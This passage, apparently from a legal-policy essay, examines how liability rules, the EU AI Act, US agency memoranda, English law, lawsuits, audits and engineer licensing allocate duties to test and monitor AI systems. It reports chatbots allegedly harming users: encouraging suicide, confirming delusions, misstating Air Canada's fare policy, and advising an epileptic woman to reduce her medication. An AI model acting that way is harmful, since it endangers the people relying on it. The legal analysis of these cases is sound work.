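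Finding 11 would probably not cover the triage tool, since the Group reserved strict liability mainly for heavy moving objects in public places. The finding's control test is still useful for duties of care, as long as courts apply it to each precaution separately. The tool company controls the software, and the hospital controls staffing and training. A court that asked only who had more control overall might excuse the party with less control from duties that only it could perform.

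### How liability changes effort on each side

Making either the developer or the deployer liable can cause the other to take less care. *Advisory algorithms and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2022) examines this with a mathematical model in which a manufacturer chooses how much to spend on a program's quality and an operator chooses how much thought to give its advice.

A clinic might buy a program that predicts whether a drug is safe for a patient. If the program predicts that the drug is safe, the clinic can prescribe it immediately, or a doctor can first work out whether it would help the patient. The doctor's review prevents harm by stopping the clinic from giving patients risky drugs that wouldn't help them, though it doesn't correct the prediction.

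Let φ be the accuracy the clinic believes the program has, v the chance that the drug is useful, w the clinic's gain if it is, h the harm to the patient if the drug is unsafe, and α the share of that harm the clinic must pay for. In the model, the extra thought is worthwhile for the clinic if it costs less than

(1 − φ)(1 − v)(αh − vw)

Suppose the drug is useful half the time, a useful drug is worth £2,000, an unsafe drug does £10,000 of harm, and the doctor's time to think the case through costs £150. If the clinic bears all the harm and correctly believes that the program is right 90% of the time, thinking the case through is worth £450, so the doctor does it. If the clinic bears less than 40% of the harm, thinking is worth less than £150, so the doctor skips it. If the manufacturer bears all the harm, the clinic has no reason to make the effort.

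These figures are a reason to make the clinic fully liable. Obidzinski and Oytana find that full operator liability works well when operators judge the program's accuracy correctly. A clinic that expects to pay for errors will offer less for an error-prone program, so the manufacturer loses money when its program is inaccurate, even if nobody sues it.

The argument fails if the clinic trusts the program too much, which is common. A clinic that believes the 90% program is 98% accurate values the extra thought at only £90 and skips it, even if it is fully liable. It will also pay little to improve a program it thinks is nearly perfect, so the manufacturer spends too little on quality. Making the manufacturer liable improves the program but removes the clinic's reason to think. When the operator's thought is worth having, the best split in the model makes the operator just liable enough to keep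 thinking. In the example, a clinic that believed the program was 95% accurate would have to bear 70% of the harm.

Obidzinski and Oytana prefer a negligence rule with a minimum level of quality. The manufacturer pays for all the harm if it falls below that level, and the operator bears it otherwise. This gives both sides a reason to take care, although a clinic that believes the system is 98% accurate would still skip the extra thought. Obidzinski and Oytana also accept that a regulator may set the standard at the wrong level, and that a court may struggle to tell careless development from bad data or misuse. Their model contains no evidence about real clinics, but it gives a good reason not to leave all the care to one side. It also supports the EU rule that a provider must state its system's accuracy in the instructions, since that may correct a clinic's misplaced trust.

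### Articles 25 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act lists emergency triage as a high-risk use. The company that makes the triage tool is the provider and owes most of the duties, while the hospital that uses it is a deployer and owes fewer. The firm that developed the language model owes only the separate duties for general-purpose models.

Article 26 requires the hospital to follow the provider's instructions and assign people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support to oversee the tool. The hospital must ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the tool and pass relevant information to the provider. If it has reason to think using the tool as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. It must also report serious incidents,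 keep the tool's logs for at least six months, and tell patients that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them.

Under these rules, the party that sees the failures informs the party that can fix them. Their weakness is that the hospital monitors the tool according to the provider's instructions. If those instructions do not specify which errors to count or how often to check, the hospital can do very little and still claim to comply. The web guide *Who is liable when an AI agent makes a mistake*, from Agent Liability EU, describes the provider's duties as largely complete before sale and the deployer's as continuous. That understates the provider's monitoring duty under Article 72.

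Under Article 25, a deployer becomes a provider when it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A hospital that writes triage instructions for an ordinary office chatbot and uses it on patients has changed the chatbot's purpose, so it takes on all the provider's duties, including testing, even if it employs no engineers. This is harsh but reasonable, since nobody else knows that the chatbot is assessing patients.

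The original provider must then supply information and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot company can therefore avoid this duty with a sentence in its terms of use. The tool company is better placed, because Article 25 requires its suppliers to agree in writing to give it the information and access it needs to comply. Like the Act's other high-risk rules, neither article applies yet.

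### Federal agencies as deployers

The US government has imposed similar duties on its own agencies in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB M-25-21). It covers high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, health, or access to jobs and credit.

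An agency must follow seven minimum practices for each high-impact use. It must test the system before deployment, write an impact assessment, monitor performance, train the system's operators, and provide suitable human oversight. It must also offer human review and appeals where appropriate, and take feedback from users and the public. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. The agency must stop any use that does not comply.

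Under the memorandum, if a vendor keeps its model secret, an agency can still test the system by sending it questions and examining the answers, or by giving the vendor test data and obtaining the results. Questioning the system directly is usually better, because the agency does not have to rely on the vendor's account of the test.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the practices in place. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* covers the 28 agencies the news site contacted. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals, reported that it had complied for 90 high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast examinations. It had retired four others or returned them to development. NASA also said it had complied, but its inventory showed that the independent review of its one high-impact use was unfinished.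 Five departments, including Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services, had neither replied nor published updated inventories.

Some agencies avoided the practices by reclassifying their AI uses. The Energy Department relabeled two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system, though these may well have been sensible corrections. The Small Business Administration had listed no high-impact uses, and in September its inspector general told it to classify such uses better, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The Internal Revenue Service had not yet assessed the risks of some of its hundreds of AI uses, according to Cohn's *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (2026).

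Hiring tools show how much the "high-impact" label matters. In August, the government's personnel office advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Under M-25-21, a use can be high-impact even if a person oversees it, but only if the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision. An agency can argue that the program only helps its recruiters decide. But if recruiters read only the 20 applications that the program ranks highest, the program has in effect rejected everyone else. M-25-21 gives the public no rights, so a rejected applicant cannot enforce it.

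### Why a human reviewer is not enough

Developers and deployers often rely on a person to catch a system's errors. Suppose a nurse and a triage tool each decide whether a patient is urgent. The nurse alone would misclassify 10% of patients, and the tool 2%. The final error rate is 10% if the nurse always follows their own judgement and 2% if they always follow the tool. Having the nurse review the tool's ratings can bring the error rate below 2% only if the nurse can recognise when the tool is wrong.

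Selbst (2020) argues in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* that users often cannot tell when an AI tool is wrong. Many of these tools are valuable because they find patterns that people cannot see. A doctor who disagrees with one may be unable to tell whether it has made a mistake or picked up something the doctor missed. If more care would not have exposed the error, the doctor was not negligent, and the injured patient cannot recover damages from the doctor. AI could therefore reduce the number of injuries while leaving the remaining victims without compensation.

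Selbst describes three further problems. People who supervise machines have limited attention and react slowly. AI brings software security flaws into decisions that previously involved no software. Its errors may also fall more heavily on some groups than on others. Selbst doubts that negligence law can adapt without legislation that at least requires AI systems to be transparent and interpretable. But Selbst resists moving all liability to manufacturers, because users could then escape responsibility by buying a more advanced computer.

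Selbst's argument is strong for an individual doctor or nurse but weaker for the hospital. A nurse cannot tell that a particular rating is wrong, but the hospital can count errors across thousands of patients and restrict the tool if there are too many. The deployer's duties should therefore fall mainly on the institution.

Tschider's *Humans Outside the Loop* (2024) makes a related argument against relying on human review. A "human in the loop" joins an algorithm in making a particular decision, usually without knowing how the system can fail. Other people have already chosen the training data, the target and the tests. If they included too few women with unusual symptoms, a nurse using the system cannot correct that by checking its output more carefully.

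Tschider adds that the reviewer can shield the developer from liability, because when a system causes harm, the developer can blame the person who was supposed to supervise it. If the injured person was also the supervisor, as with a driver using a driver-assistance system, the developer can use the same argument to reduce or defeat the claim. Tschider wants a statute that moves liability to the humans outside the loop who design, test and manage AI systems.

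Human review is still useful when the reviewer has information that the system lacks and time to use it. A nurse can see that a patient is grey and sweating even if the notes do not mention it. But people make mistakes too. One remote worker wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus's signals were off. A developer that relies on human review to make its system safe should test the reviewers and the system together, under normal working conditions, and count the errors in the final decisions.

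### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group backed by the Ministry of Justice, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement on how English law treats unintended harm from AI. Lavy, Munden and colleagues wrote it because few such cases have reached the courts. The statement does not bind judges, but they have often cited the Taskforce's earlier ones. The Taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes between companies in the supply chain, and negligence law to cover much of the rest.

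The statement gives the example of a tool that helps radiologists read scans. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the tool's developer may owe patients a duty of care if it knew or should have known that errors were likely, would be hard for radiologists to detect, and would cause harm. This rule is sensible because it strengthens the developer's duty when human reviewers are less able to catch errors. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) notes that the statement cites *Hollis v Dow Corning*, a 1995 Canadian case in which the court held a breast implant maker liable for failing to warn a surgeon properly that the implants could rupture.

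The developer of a general model is unlikely to owe a duty for uses that it could not foresee or that others had not tested enough. Under that approach, the triage company would normally be responsible for failing to test the model on emergency patients. The model developer's position would be much weaker if it had advertised the model to hospitals for triage, because it could hardly claim that this use was unforeseeable.

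A National Health Service trust, the public body that runs a hospital, has a non-delegable duty to its patients, so it remains liable even if it hires someone else to do the work. It could therefore be liable for a fault in an AI tool even if it took every reasonable step itself. The trust could then seek a contribution from the developer, and Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) stresses the importance of a contract that entitles it to recover the money. The Expert Group wanted a similar result in Europe, with a hospital liable for a surgical robot's mistakes as it would be for an employee's. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* explains that English law does not allow this kind of vicarious liability for an AI system, because the system is not a legal person.

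The statement also suggests that a developer is more likely to have taken on a duty of care if it has previously issued updates to address risks. A&O Shearman recognises that this could discourage safety updates, but expects the fear of causing harm to outweigh that effect. A statute requiring such updates from every developer would avoid the problem, because a developer could not escape the duty by doing nothing.

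### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

The Taskforce expects a business to be responsible for its chatbot's false statements if it presents the chatbot as communicating with its authority. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia had reached this conclusion in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to its answer, Moffatt could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, and the airline refused a refund.

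Air Canada denied liability for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

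The decision does not bind other courts. It also leaves open how much testing would have been enough, because the airline provided no evidence about how the chatbot worked. But the tribunal was right to place the duty on Air Canada. The airline knew its fare rules best, no matter who built the chatbot, and could have asked the chatbot a few hundred questions about them before launch. It could also have compared customers' complaints with the chatbot's answers.

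### Contracts that move the risk

A law that assigns a duty to the right company may have little effect if a contract makes someone else pay. Tschider describes how developers limit their liability, disclaim warranties and require customers to cover their losses. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) emphasises the need for contracts that clearly allocate responsibility, because it can be hard to trace which company influenced an AI system's output.

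A&O Shearman calls companies like the triage vendor the "squeezed middle". Suppose a patient wins £2 million from a hospital because of a fault in the language model. The triage company has promised to cover the hospital's losses in full, but the model developer's terms limit its liability to £50,000. If the triage company has only £500,000 in assets and insurance, the hospital recovers £550,000 and bears the other £1.45 million. The model developer pays 2.5% of the cost of its own fault, so it has little financial reason to prevent the next one.

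The patient is protected from the worst of this, because English law does not let a business use a contract term or notice to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and because the patient never agreed to the companies' terms. But how the companies divide the cost among themselves affects how careful each one is. Large buyers may be able to negotiate, while a small clinic will usually have to accept the seller's standard terms. Pinsent Masons' *Supplier AI use 'requires new approaches to liability and risk allocation'* advises banks and insurers to consider stronger protection when their suppliers use AI.

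Kretschmer and colleagues propose a ban on passing the duty to correct to customers by contract. Extending that ban to all risk-sharing would go too far, since a hospital that ignores clear instructions should bear more of the cost. A better rule would let companies divide the cost of compensation but not contract out of their duties to test, share information and repair faults. Contracts can also support those duties. The hospital could insist on the right to run its own tests, notice before anyone changes the underlying model, and a deadline for repairing dangerous faults. In return, it could send the triage company regular data on its patients' outcomes.

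## Proving a breach and enforcing the duties

Suppose the triage tool rates a woman as non-urgent, she waits four hours, and a heart attack permanently damages her heart. She suspects that the developer never tested the tool on women with unusual symptoms, but she has only her own medical record. The developer has the test plan, the results, other hospitals' complaints and every earlier version of the software.

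In the United States, she could get these documents through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. But her complaint would first have to survive a motion to dismiss, and she would then need an expert to interpret the documents, who might charge more than the claim is worth. In much of continental Europe, claimants have traditionally had no general right to the other side's documents. Proposals to help her would either give her access to more evidence or reduce the amount she needs to win.

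### Logs and reversed burdens

The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies wanted producers to build in logging where records of how a technology operated are typically essential for finding out whether it caused harm. The duty would apply only where logging is proportionate, given its cost, the size of the risk, whether the information is available elsewhere, and the effect on other people's rights. The triage tool's log might contain the nurse's notes, the rating, the time and the software version.

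If the log was missing, or the patient could not get reasonable access to it, a court would presume whatever she needed the log to prove, unless the defendant showed otherwise. A hospital that had to pay because the tool kept no log could recover the money from the producer.

A careful developer needs little beyond storage and privacy protection to keep logs. The EU AI Act will require logging for high-risk systems, but the minimum retention period is only six months, while a person injured by a defective product has three years to sue under EU law. A patient who consults a lawyer after a year may find that the hospital has lawfully deleted the log. Legislators who want logs to help victims should make the two periods match.

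A log records what the tool did, but not how well the company tested it. To address this, the Expert Group proposed shifting the burden of proof. If a company broke a safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, the company would have to disprove causation, fault or a defect. For example, a company that skipped a required test on representative patients might have to show that the test would not have revealed the problem. Failing to date a test report would probably not shift the burden.

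Victims would normally still have to prove what caused their injury. A court could ease that burden after considering, for example, how likely the technology was to have contributed, whether it had a known defect, and how far anyone could trace what happened inside it. If the victim proved that the technology caused the harm, but proving fault would be disproportionately difficult or expensive, the court could also make the defendant prove that it was not at fault.

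Reversing the burden of proof changes the result when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose there are 100 such claims, each for €100,000, and the developer was careful in 60 of them. If claimants bear the burden, 40 people lose a total of €4 million they deserve, whereas if developers bear it, they pay €6 million they do not owe. The best argument for reversal is that developers can cheaply reduce the number of inconclusive cases by keeping good records, while claimants can do almost nothing to reduce it. Developers that were careful but kept poor records would lose the most from reversal.

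### Disclosure and presumptions in Europe and Canada

Under Article 9 of the EU's Product Liability Directive, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The patient might produce her notes, the tool's rating and research on missed heart attacks in women, then ask for the company's test results by sex. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets.

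Article 10 leaves the burden of proof on the claimant but creates presumptions that the defendant can rebut. The court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm. It must presume causation if the product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect. If the technology's complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

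How much this last rule helps claimants depends on the country. Irish courts already ask civil claimants to show only that something is more likely than not, so the rule may add little there. German judges normally have to be firmly convinced, so it could make a big difference in Germany. Even a careful developer has to pay lawyers to find and review documents, and cannot be sure what a court will count as "excessive" difficulty.

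The Directive does not cover discrimination claims. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022 for fault-based claims, might have helped with them. Its definition of a duty of care covered standards of conduct that protect fundamental rights as well as life and property, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025).

The proposal would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. If a defendant refused, the court would presume that the defendant had breached its duty of care. If a claimant proved a relevant breach, the court could presume that the breach had affected the system's output, as long as this was reasonably likely. For example, if a rejected applicant proved that a provider had never examined its data for bias, the court could presume that this failure had contributed to her rejection,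 though she would still have needed a claim under national law.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. EU equality law already makes an employer disprove discrimination once an applicant establishes facts that suggest it. But in *Meister* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, or on what criteria. The court also held that an employer's refusal to give any information could count as evidence against it. The directive would have given applicants a better way to get the facts.

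Canada has no general tort of discrimination, so a similar gap exists there. The British Columbia Law Institute's *Report on Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2024) includes recommendations on both negligent and intentional algorithmic discrimination. The Institute also considered the two European proposals and recommended helping claimants, in appropriate cases, when they have difficulty proving fault. It designed its recommendations so that either courts or legislatures could adopt them. A court could also compare a developer's conduct with the Institute's list of good practices for developers, which includes independent validation, logging, monitoring and updating.

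### Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine

Some models behave so badly that a claimant arguably should not have to investigate how the developer tested them. Ramakrishnan gives the examples of a model that encourages a user to commit suicide and one that confirms a psychotic user's delusions. Under the proposed malfunction doctrine, proof of such behaviour would be enough evidence of carelessness to get the claim to a jury. The jury would not need to hear from an expert to find the developer careless, and it could decide either way. In a stronger version of the doctrine, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful.

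The doctrine is based on *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), an old rule that lets a jury infer carelessness from the kind of accident that carelessness usually causes. In the classic English case, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by. Ramakrishnan suggests defining a malfunction either as behaviour that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, or as behaviour that violates a clear expectation of safety.

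One reason for the proposal is that claimants may struggle to find expert witnesses. Former employees of the leading AI companies founded many of the main independent testing organisations, and Ramakrishnan thinks many such experts probably still hold shares in those companies. The organisations also depend on the companies for access to models, which gives them a strong reason not to testify.

One objection is that claimants who can win without investigating will expose less about how developers work. Ramakrishnan replies that it is unfair to make a deserving claimant pay for an investigation that mainly benefits others. Claimants would also still have good reason to investigate, because juries award more in punitive damages when they learn how badly a company behaved.

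A malfunction is stronger evidence of carelessness when such failures are rarer among careful developers. Suppose nine developers in ten are careful, and all have the same number of users. If careless developers' models encourage suicide 100 times as often as careful developers' models, there is a 92% chance that a given case involves a careless developer. If they do so only five times as often, the chance is 36%. A service with hundreds of millions of users may have a few such failures however careful its developer is. This favours the weaker version of the doctrine, which lets the jury consider the developer's tests and failure rate before deciding.

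The doctrine would allow developers a defence that is unavailable under strict liability, and Ramakrishnan thinks this matters most when a disaster could bankrupt the company. In one of the article's examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause $200 billion of harm. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and leaves a 1% risk, an advanced one costs $50 million and leaves 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and leaves 0.1%.

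Under strict liability, upgrading from the basic programme to the advanced one would cost the developer $40 million and save it only $25 million on average, because the developer cannot lose more than its $5 billion. If courts accepted the advanced programme as reasonable care, the upgrade would remove the developer's whole expected loss of $50 million, so it would be worthwhile. The comprehensive programme costs $190 million more than the basic one and would save the developer at most $50 million, so on these figures negligence would not encourage it, although Ramakrishnan thinks it would. Yet upgrading from the advanced programme to the comprehensive one would prevent $800 million of harm on average for an extra $150 million.

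The doctrine would do little to help the heart attack patient. Even a well-tested triage tool will miss some heart attacks, so a single mistake is not an obvious malfunction, and she would need the company's test results to prove a breach.

### The chatbot cases in American courts

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first prominent test of how American courts would treat claims of careless chatbot design. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service where users talk to chatbots that play characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. She alleged, among other things, that the company had made its chatbots seem human and had not properly checked users' ages.

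In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed. The company argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected the chatbot's output, but the judge was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas expressed in the conversations. The judge also found that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care, because the company had released an app that created a foreseeable risk. The judge dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

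At this stage of a case, a judge assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true. The ruling therefore established that a chatbot company can owe a duty of care, but the judge did not decide how much testing that duty requires or whether the company had done enough. No jury decided those questions either, because Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families.

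*Raine v. OpenAI* is more directly about testing. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued that August. As Ramakrishnan reports, their complaint alleges that OpenAI launched GPT-4o early to beat a Google release by one day, and cut months of planned safety evaluation to a week. It also alleges that Sam Altman, the chief executive, overruled staff who wanted more time for adversarial testing. According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems had flagged hundreds of Adam's messages about self-harm, but the company did not intervene.

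OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025. It argued that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The claims about testing were still allegations when Ramakrishnan's article appeared in 2026. The family could make them so early partly because employees had told the *Washington Post* in 2024 about the week of testing, and other claimants may not have such a source.

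Families have continued to sue OpenAI. On 16 October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents claimants, announced three more negligence suits against the company, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that later that month, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued over her death, alleging that ChatGPT had given her a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medicine.

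Even a claimant who wins may not be paid in full. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, blaming "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company owed more than $50 million and planned an auction starting from a $20 million bid by Disney. Each creditor would recover less than 40 cents on the dollar if the sale raised only $20 million, the company had no other assets, and all creditors ranked equally. The Expert Group recommended considering compulsory insurance where potential harm is frequent or severe and the operator is unlikely to be able to compensate victims.

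### Bills to create a duty of care for chatbots

No federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026). The group, which campaigns for AI regulation, wants Congress to impose a duty of care on developers and deployers. Both would have to take precautions against foreseeable harm to minors, evaluate their products for it, and publish the results.

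Americans for Responsible Innovation cites a test published in October 2026 by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy organisation, which found that ChatGPT for Teens did not reliably refer teenagers in crisis to a hotline or professional. The group argues that OpenAI would probably have caught this before release if the law had required risk assessments. That is plausible, since outsiders found the problem by testing the finished product. The proposal to publish results matters more than the general duty of reasonable care. With only that duty, families would still struggle to prove what the company had failed to test.

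In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a broader bill, the AI LEAD Act. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for careless design or failure to warn.

California has gone further than Congress for companion chatbots. SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, requires operators to get independent child safety audits. A child who suffers actual harm from a violation can sue, or a parent can sue on the child's behalf. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) notes that every other new AI and privacy law from that session leaves enforcement to state agencies or the attorney general.

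### Fines under the EU AI Act

A regulator can act without waiting for a victim. Under the AI Act, national authorities can demand a high-risk system's documentation, the data used to train and test it, and in some cases its source code. They therefore largely avoid the evidence problem that claimants face, provided they have staff who can understand what they receive.

A company that breaches its duties as a provider or deployer of a high-risk system can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The limits are €35 million or 7% for banned practices, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities false information. For small companies, the lower of the two figures applies. No company can be fined for breaching the high-risk duties until those duties apply. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models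 up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

How well the fines deter companies depends on how often authorities find breaches. Suppose a company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million for failing to test properly, and skipping the tests saves it €2 million. If authorities catch one such company in 50, the expected fine is at most €1.2 million, which is less than the company saves. If they catch one in 20, the expected fine can reach €3 million, which is more than it saves.

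Victims do not receive the money from fines. But if an authority investigates and finds that a product breached a safety requirement, an injured person can use that finding to seek the Product Liability Directive's presumption that the product was defective.

### California's auditor laws

Public authorities are unlikely to have enough engineers to examine every system, and some legislatures want private auditors to do part of the work. California passed two laws on this in September 2026. WilmerHale counts California as the third state with such a framework, after Connecticut and Virginia, though CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* (2026) reports that the governor's office called the standards the nation's first.

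California's AB 1405 regulates auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must set up a public registry of auditors by January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of compliance with state law. Auditors must not seek a job with a client during an audit or have interests that would impair their independence. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. In 2025 the agency estimated that an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost it $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

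SB 813 creates a more selective status, "independent verification organisation", for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must publish the criteria for this status by January 2028, according to the text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Companies don't have to hire these organisations. The software industry group BSA called the scheme premature because California had no general requirement for private companies to have their AI audited. But California now requires audits of companion chatbots, so it has at least one immediate reason to check who performs them.

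The main risk is capture, in which auditors come to serve the companies they are supposed to check. SB 813 lets the audited company pay the auditor at market rates, but payment can't depend on the result. The auditor still knows that a company it fails may hire another auditor the next year. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client until 12 months after the audit, but the final law's ban on seeking or accepting such a job applies only during the audit.

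Good rules can reduce capture. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied auditors who measured factories' pollution. Normally the factories chose and paid the auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less. California's laws let the audited company choose and pay its auditor, so they lack the experiment's most important safeguards.

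A second risk is that auditors check paperwork without finding out whether the system works. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, when companies followed formal procedures but overlooked uncomfortable facts about safety. SB 813 defines a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. An auditor could confirm that the triage company has a testing procedure without discovering that the tool misses heart attacks in women. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a June 2026 draft that also provided for advanced standards on the safety of systems in operation. The final law does not provide for them.

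One reply is to require more than documents. Kierans and colleagues want companies to record how they dealt with safety problems and why they accepted particular risks. They point to aviation software, where outside reviewers check detailed records from the whole development process. In June 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, proposed requiring developers of the most advanced models to give independent evaluators access to those models and to unredacted risk reports. According to the Assembly committee, the evaluators would publish their disagreements with the developer. That would make a superficial review easier to spot, but the developer would still choose its evaluator.

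### Whether passing an audit protects a developer in court

Under the final version of California's SB 813, an audit performed to one of the bill's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, so passing one helps a developer but does not protect it from liability. The first version, in March 2025, would have given certified systems immunity from civil claims, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). By May, the bill instead presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

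The final rule is the best of the three. Immunity would have encouraged developers to look for the most lenient certifier and left injured people with no remedy when the certifier missed a serious fault. Under the May version, the heart attack patient would have had to overcome a presumption about tests she had never seen. Now a jury can ask what the auditor examined, who chose the auditor and whether the company fixed the problems found.

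In the EU, too, a provider that is presumed to comply with the AI Act because it followed a harmonised standard can still be liable for a defective product. Kierans and colleagues point out that American courts can also use voluntary standards to judge whether a developer took reasonable care.

Ramakrishnan suggests that a developer pay extra damages if it wrongfully injured someone and had not hired competent independent auditors to look for that kind of risk. After certain catastrophes, its directors and officers would be personally liable too. This would give developers a reason to hire auditors without taking anything away from victims. Courts would have to examine auditors' independence closely, because otherwise a developer could avoid the penalty by hiring an uncritical auditor.

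### Licensing AI engineers

The legal scholar Sharma would require engineers to hold a licence to work on commercial AI products. To get one, they would have to complete some standard training and demonstrate competence. They would also have to follow technical and ethical rules, and professional tribunals could discipline those who broke them. An engineer who did seriously careless work could lose the right to practise, even if nobody was injured or the people injured couldn't afford to sue.

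Sharma argues that many failures result from bad engineering decisions that a licensed profession could prevent. Developers produced hundreds of AI tools for COVID-19 within months, some in four weeks. Reviewers later found basic errors in the tools' training or testing and judged none fit for use on patients, but some hospitals were already using them. A licensed engineer would have had a personal reason to refuse to release such a tool, and could have pointed to binding rules when an employer objected.

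Choi was wary of a professional standard because the field is young and lacks agreed standards. Sharma sees these as reasons to create a profession that would make engineers share what they know and settle on common rules. This answers part of Choi's objection, since a profession can agree on how to separate test data from training data, but it may agree much less readily on when a powerful model is safe enough to release.

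Licensing also carries a risk of capture. Established engineers could set requirements that keep out competitors, and members of the tribunals might hope to work for the companies whose engineers they judge. Sharma acknowledges the danger of anticompetitive practices, but notes that even harsh critics of professional licensing accept it for services that require great expertise, are hard for customers to evaluate, and affect society widely. Including members of the public on the tribunals and publishing their decisions would reduce the risk.

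Licensing can also become a formality if engineers only have to pass an exam once. A better system would test practical work, require regular renewal and investigate serious failures. It would also have to be compulsory. The American body that runs engineering exams introduced an exam for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it.

The proposal's greatest weakness is that engineers often do not decide when to release a model. If the allegations in *Raine* are true, OpenAI's staff asked for more testing and the chief executive overruled them. A licence would have helped them only if the company could not have launched without their approval. Lawmakers could require a named, licensed engineer to sign the safety evaluation before release, as engineers already sign off on bridges and buildings. They could also protect that engineer from being fired for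 refusing to sign.

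## Whether the duties prevent harm

Audits, lawsuits and licences are worth their cost only if they reduce injuries and make decisions fairer. The EU's high-risk rules do not apply yet, so nobody can measure whether they do this. The case for precautionary duties therefore depends on economic theory, a few early studies of AI rules, and stronger evidence from older fields.

### Shavell's four considerations

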